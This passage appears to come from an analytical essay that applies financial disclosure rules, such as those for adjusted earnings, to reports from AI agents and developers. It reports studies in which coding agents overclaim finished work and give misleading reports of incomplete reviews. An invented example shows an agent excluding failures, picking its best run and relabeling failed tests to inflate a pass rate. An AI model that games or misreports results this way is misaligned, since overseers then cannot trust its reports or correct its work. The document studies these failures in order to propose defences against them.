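Some of the selection looks like error. An agent trying to impress readers would have no reason to choose the first four datasets on a randomly ordered list, or to report the lower of two scores because it came first in the instructions. The preference for high test scores came from a selection step that had access to those scores, a flaw the systems' designers could fix.

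Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' reports covered about the same share of actions whether or not the session later needed human correction. If agents were hiding trouble, their reports might be expected to cover a smaller share when sessions went badly. But the more an agent departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble that plan instead of what it had done. The agent may have been covering up the departure, or it may just have reused wording from earlier in the session.

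Training is the most likely explanation for much of the overclaiming. If a grader sees only the final report, an agent that falsely claims to have finished can score as well as one that did finish, and better than one that admits a gap. Smyth and colleagues add that training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported, in which case training would not have taught them to stop claiming success when the work got harder. The researchers did not test either explanation. OpenAI did attribute false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, so the new training either didn't go far enough or didn't carry over to reviewing files.

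This does not rule out deliberate deception in particular cases. Smyth and colleagues defined overclaiming so that they would not have to judge intent, which makes the measurement more reliable but means it does not show whether an overclaim was deliberate.

### What overseers do with the reports

These studies also don't establish how often a misleading report changes the decision of an overseer, the person or body that relies on it. Yang and colleagues provide the closest evidence from real work. After a user challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although the median time was 5.6 minutes. These figures cover only the cases that users caught, so the more serious ones, in which a developer accepted unfinished work and never found out, would not appear in the data.

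Liang and colleagues measured decisions, but only about shopping. Researchers could give overseers the same incomplete review with different reports attached, one false, one that omits the gap and one that discloses it, and count how many approved the work after reading each. Without an experiment like this, the missed defects show what readers could lose by trusting a report, but not how many readers trust it.

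### Testing many models and publishing one

Developers face a similar temptation when they compete on public rankings. Users of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers had tested several private variants of a model there and made only their preferred one public. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. This resembles fund incubation, except that testing a variant takes weeks instead of years.

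As with funds, the best of 27 scores is partly luck, because each score depends on which users happened to vote. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference between the two identical copies was within the normal margin of error. That is true, but a developer that publishes the higher of two such scores still benefits from chance. LMArena had a better argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulated gains are inconsistent: about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and 50 points from 20 in another. The gains also depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants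 would differ. LMArena put the gain from luck at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in. It also argued that if one variant really is better, everyone benefits when the developer finds it. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the developers they criticized, and LMArena has an interest in defending its own rankings.

Meta listed a version of Llama 4 on Arena that it had customized to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators wrote at the time that Meta should have made the customization clearer.

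The policy has since changed in part. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, Arena marks a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until the model has collected enough votes after its release. This addresses luck directly, because those votes played no part in choosing the variant. The rule is broader than LMArena's first plan, which would have applied only when a developer tested more than ten variants at once. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the Arena and released versions are identical.

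Developers may still test multiple variants, and Arena gives them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on variants, perhaps three at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. The policy includes neither and doesn't require anyone to disclose how many variants a developer tried.

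## Applying the financial rules to AI reports

Suppose Larkfield, the invented instrument maker, asks an AI coding agent to rewrite the software that runs its instruments. Larkfield supplies 1,000 tests, and the finished software passes 836. The agent attributes 120 of the 164 failures to "environment errors", meaning faults in the test machine rather than in its code. It excludes those 120 tests and reports that the software "passes 95% of valid tests". The arithmetic is right, because 836 is 95% of the remaining 880.

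### A sample report

Under rules like those for adjusted earnings, the agent would have to write something closer to this invented illustration:

> **New software passes 836 of 1,000 tests (83.6%)**
>
> Leaving out 120 failures that appear to come from the test machine, it passes 836 of 880 (95.0%).

| | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 836 | 164 | 83.6% |
| Remove: network timeouts | – | −70 | 89.9% |
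| Remove: missing software packages | – | −35 | 93.4% |
| Remove: cause unknown | – | −15 | 95.0% |
| Without environment errors | 836 | 44 | 95.0% |

The standard figure, 83.6%, comes first. The reconciliation shows how doubtful some of the exclusions are. A network timeout may be caused by the machine or by new code that is too slow. The missing packages may be Larkfield's mistake, or the agent may have failed to list them as requirements. No evidence supports classifying the last 15 exclusions as environment errors. A reader who accepts only the timeouts can use 89.9%.

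As with the café gain at Trump Hotels, the table shows only what the agent took out. Suppose the faulty machine also marked 60 tests as passed because it reused old results. Both the 83.6% and the 95.0% include those passes, so they would not appear in the reconciliation. If all 60 should have failed, the true pass rate is 77.6%.

Unlike investors, Larkfield can repair the machine and run the 120 tests again, and it could have the results the same day. If 90 of the 120 still fail, those 90 were not environment errors, and the score is 866 out of 1,000. Larkfield should also rerun some of the tests that passed. Rerunning only the failures could inflate the score, because it would correct random failures but leave random passes in place.

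### Retries and human corrections

A fund's net return deducts what investors paid to get it. The closest equivalent for an agent is a score that deducts the extra help it needed:

| | Tests passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 836 | 83.6% |
| Passed only on a second or later try | −96 | |
| Passed only after a Larkfield engineer fixed the code | −40 | |
| Passed first time, without help | 700 | 70.0% |

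This would catch an agent that takes credit for an engineer's work or reruns an unreliable test until it passes. It would miss unrecorded help, such as a hint in a conversation, and it leaves out computing costs.

Which deductions to make depends on what the reader wants to know, much as the choice between actual and model fees depends on what the audience will pay. A manager deciding whether to install the software should count the engineer's 40 fixes, since they are part of it and work, but a manager deciding whether to let the agent work alone next time should leave them out. The 96 retries matter to both managers, because software that passes a test on the third try may fail in a customer's laboratory.

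### All runs in a set window

The agent may have run the full set of tests on the finished software several times and reported the best result. If five runs gave 79.1%, 80.4%, 83.6%, 81.2% and 80.7%, it would have reported 83.6%, although the average is 81.0%. A rule like the fixed periods for fund returns would require the agent to disclose every run between two set points, here the completion of the code and the report.

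The window has to start when the code is complete, because earlier failures only show that the work was unfinished. But that lets the agent influence when the window opens. Similarly, funds can't choose their periods, but they can choose when to advertise. The agent could keep testing privately, declare the code complete after a good result, and then make only one official run. Larkfield could prevent this by making the official run itself, at a time the agent doesn't choose.

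### A complete log of attempts

The agent might also have written four versions of the software and submitted the one with the highest score. The equivalent of a composite would be a log of every attempt, including abandoned ones, and the report would say how many there were. That number alone is useful, since readers of fund advertisements became more skeptical when they learned how many funds the company ran.

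A log would reveal selection among versions unless the agent can decide what counts as an attempt. The agent could label two of the four versions "exploration" and report that it made only two attempts. As with composites, the definition has to come before the results. Larkfield could, for example, define an attempt as any version on which the agent runs more than 100 tests.

### No unexplained change of metric

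If last month's report gave the share of tests passed and this month's gives the share of features working, Larkfield can't tell whether the software has improved. Under the SEC staff's answer on consistency, the agent would explain the change and recalculate last month's figure using the new metric. This is easy to enforce, because a program can compare the two reports. Checking consistency wouldn't help with a metric that was badly chosen from the start, or with a first report, because there is no earlier one to compare it with.

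AI developers often change their testing methods. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces how they reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks and later models on all 500. OpenAI used 477 from o3-mini onwards. Anthropic averaged scores over five trials for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and five again for Opus 4.7. It also turned the models' reasoning off and later turned it back on.

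Leaving out 23 of 500 tasks could noticeably change a model's score. A model that solves 400 of the 500 scores 80.0%. If it failed all 23 omitted tasks, it would score 83.9% on the other 477, and if it solved all 23, it would score 79.0%. Companies may have had good technical reasons for leaving tasks out, but a reader comparing 80.0% with 83.9% would think one model was better. The number of trials is less of a problem because averaging more trials makes a score steadier without tending to raise it.

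### STREAM

Researchers and lawmakers have already written reporting rules for developers. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each.

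Several criteria resemble the financial rules. A developer must state how many questions it used. For full credit, a developer that used only part of a test must also give the size of the original and explain how it chose the subset. Developers must also report the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and the version of the model tested, and explain any departure from the test designer's recommended scoring. All of this must appear in the model report itself, whereas Regulation G is less strict about spoken figures.

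If Larkfield's agent followed STREAM's criterion on test size, it would have to disclose the 880 tests, the original 1,000 and the reason for the difference. It wouldn't have to print 83.6%, because the criterion doesn't require a score on the full 1,000. A reader who knew that all the excluded tests were failures could calculate that score. STREAM also has no rule about which number comes first.

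McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to judge only reporting, so a badly designed test can score full marks if the developer describes it fully. That is a sensible division of labor, and Regulation G's reconciliation requirement works the same way. STREAM allows a developer to withhold dangerous details if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to three model reports from the spring of 2025, partly to learn which criteria developers would find hard to meet. STREAM is a proposal, so developers are not legally required to follow it.

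### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report with each new model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that redacts anything must describe, as far as it safely can, the kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years.

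The law also forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they follow their own published safety framework. These prohibitions resemble Rule 100(b) of Regulation G, but they exempt statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A statement must meet both conditions, so the exception probably wouldn't protect a developer that was honest but careless, as the SEC found DXC to be.

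Because the ban covers statements, it probably applies to half-truths but not to silence, although the separate duty to publish limits how much a developer can leave unsaid. The ban doesn't require a standard figure or a reconciliation, and it has no rule on prominence. A developer could report that its model failed 95% of the dangerous tasks it was given, after excluding some that the model completed, and the state would have to show that the omission was material and misleading. The ban would not cover a claim about ordinary coding ability, like the 95% from Larkfield's agent.

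Enforcement in California is only beginning. In November 2026 the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Some of the allegations concern deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). A judgment on those allegations could show how much a developer may leave out of a safety statement.

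New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check it. US policy on adjusted earnings divides the work between companies and government in a similar way.

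### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, but developers may choose another, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter must report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, on how they identified, analyzed and reduced the most serious risks. They must do this before putting the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice key takeaways*.

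The AI Office is better equipped than the public to read AI reports, because it can question developers. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after those powers took effect. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

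A report to a regulator can contain sensitive detail that a public document such as an earnings release can't, but it doesn't correct a misleading number in the developer's own announcement.

### The accounting comparison

Others have compared AI reporting with accounting. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) liken system cards to financial statements, and a developer's safety and security measures to the internal controls that financial auditors examine. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* cites GAAP and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, as precedents for not leaving measurement to developers. Its author also wrote OpenAI's post on flaws in SWE-bench Verified.

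Both works concentrate on outside auditors, while Regulation G mainly governs what a company itself discloses. One proposal in the LessWrong post is close to the non-GAAP rules. If a developer wants the auditor to run a test with the developer's own tools, the auditor would also run a standard version and publish both numbers.

The case for applying the financial rules to AI is that they work in finance, at least in part, under certain conditions, and that similar conditions hold for AI. It needs five premises:

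1. There is an agreed standard figure.
2. Someone other than the presenter holds the records.
3. Readers use the reconciliation.
4. Violations cost the presenter something.
5. Regulators revise the rules faster than presenters find new omissions.

### Whether there is a standard figure

Larkfield's software has a standard figure because Larkfield wrote the tests before the work began, though Larkfield has to make sure the agent can't edit them. Some other tasks have a natural standard figure, such as the number of files an agent opened out of the number it was asked to review. A request to summarize the research on a topic has no such figure.

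Comparisons between models are harder because benchmarks become less useful over time. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores had come to reflect how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After an audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

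Some of those tasks have tests so strict that correct work fails, and others have tests so loose that incomplete work passes. Excluding broken tasks is as defensible as excluding the cost of a one-time factory closure, provided the developer excludes both kinds. A developer that dropped only the overly strict ones would be doing what Trump Hotels did when it excluded a one-time charge from its earnings but kept a one-time gain.

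Some of the capabilities that most worry overseers have no benchmark that could serve as a standard. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which tested abilities central to a loss of human control, such as evading oversight. The paper also argues that a result is incomplete if the evaluator doesn't justify the choice of metric, which is similar to Item 10(e)'s requirement that companies explain why a measure is useful.

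The financial rules depend on having a standard measure to compare other numbers with. GAAP has flaws, but the Financial Accounting Standards Board maintains it, and every US public company has to use it. AI benchmarks have no such body. When the overseer wrote the tests for a task, those tests can serve as the standard, but claims about models in general mostly have no equivalent.

### Who holds the records

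An agent works through software that can record every file it opens and every command it runs. If Larkfield controls that software, it has a more complete record of the agent's work than any auditor has of a company's. Larkfield could look up the error message for each of the 120 excluded tests, or have a program do it, whereas DXC's assistant controller never got the documents behind the company's exclusions. But the log has to be kept where the agent can't alter it, and it doesn't record the reasons for the agent's actions.

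An AI developer holds its own records and decides who sees them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators rarely if ever saw a model's training data or inner workings, and seldom had more than a few weeks to test it. They propose four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer, but they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. They also warn that financial audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud.

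California has begun to build a system of outside checks on AI. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. Advisers to the governor have also recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development, but these recommendations are not law.

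### Whether readers use the reconciliation

This premise is only partly true in finance, where analysts use reconciliations but many other readers probably don't. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* asserts that most people skip the methodology behind an AI score and just compare the number with the last one. That is plausible, but the post includes no measurements to support it, and no one has tested whether a reconciliation like Larkfield's changes what a manager approves.

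The reader may also be a program, which can check all 120 exclusions. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes a program that verifies investment memos written by AI. The program checks separately whether a figure follows GAAP and whether its metric and period match the source. The paper cautions that this isn't a full check of a company's reconciliations, and the same limit would apply to checking an agent's reconciliations. A program can confirm that 836 divided by 880 is 95%, but deciding whether a timeout was the machine's fault takes judgment.

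A figure's prominence may matter somewhat to an AI model reading a report, though it seems to matter less than it would to a busy manager. One of the AI research systems described earlier chose its datasets largely by their order on a list. If Larkfield uses an AI model to read the reports, it should test whether putting the 95% figure first changes the model's verdict.

### What a violation costs

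A fine gives a company's managers a reason to follow the rules. An agent has no money and no shareholders, so fining it would achieve nothing. Larkfield can reject its work, restrict what it may do unsupervised or switch to another supplier. These responses protect Larkfield, but they change the agent's future reports only if its developer notices and retrains it.

Training can penalize misleading reports, but only those that graders catch. If graders catch crude falsehoods and miss skillful omissions, training could replace the falsehoods with omissions, much as companies appear to have moved ordinary costs into special items. However, a successful correction applies to every copy of the model at once, whereas the SEC has to write to companies one by one.

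Fines can work on developers if they are large enough. According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, $1 million is about eight minutes of sales, while the EU's fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about 11 days of sales. The EU's penalty is therefore a deterrent in theory, while California's depends more on bad publicity.

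### Keeping the rules up to date

Companies had years between rounds of SEC staff guidance to find new ways to present adjusted earnings, but an agent can find one with every report. Suppose Larkfield's 1,000 tests fall into 20 groups of 50, and the software is equally good at all of them. By luck alone, the best group is expected to have a pass rate of about 93%. The agent could report that the software "passes 93% of calibration tests" without excluding any tests from that group. If it also tried grouping the tests by age, length and programming language, it would probably find a higher pass rate. A person could do this too, but it would take an afternoon instead of a few seconds.

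A rule against each new metric would always come too late. A more practical rule would copy the SEC staff's 2025 answer on extracted performance by requiring any result for part of a set to appear alongside the result for the whole set. Larkfield could also name the metric before the work starts. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors be free to define metrics themselves instead of only checking the ones a developer picked.

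Lawmakers are poorly placed to keep the rules up to date. SB 53 requires a state department to reassess some of the law's definitions by 2027 and every year after, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). But only the legislature can adopt any changes. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general make them directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law didn't cover a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's models, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

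An overseer that sets its own rules can move much faster because it doesn't need a public comment period. If Larkfield finds that its agent has started calling failed tests "skipped", it can change the required format that afternoon and have a program reject any report in which passes, failures and exclusions don't add up to 1,000. It can also apply the new format to old logs to see how often the agent had relabeled failed tests before.
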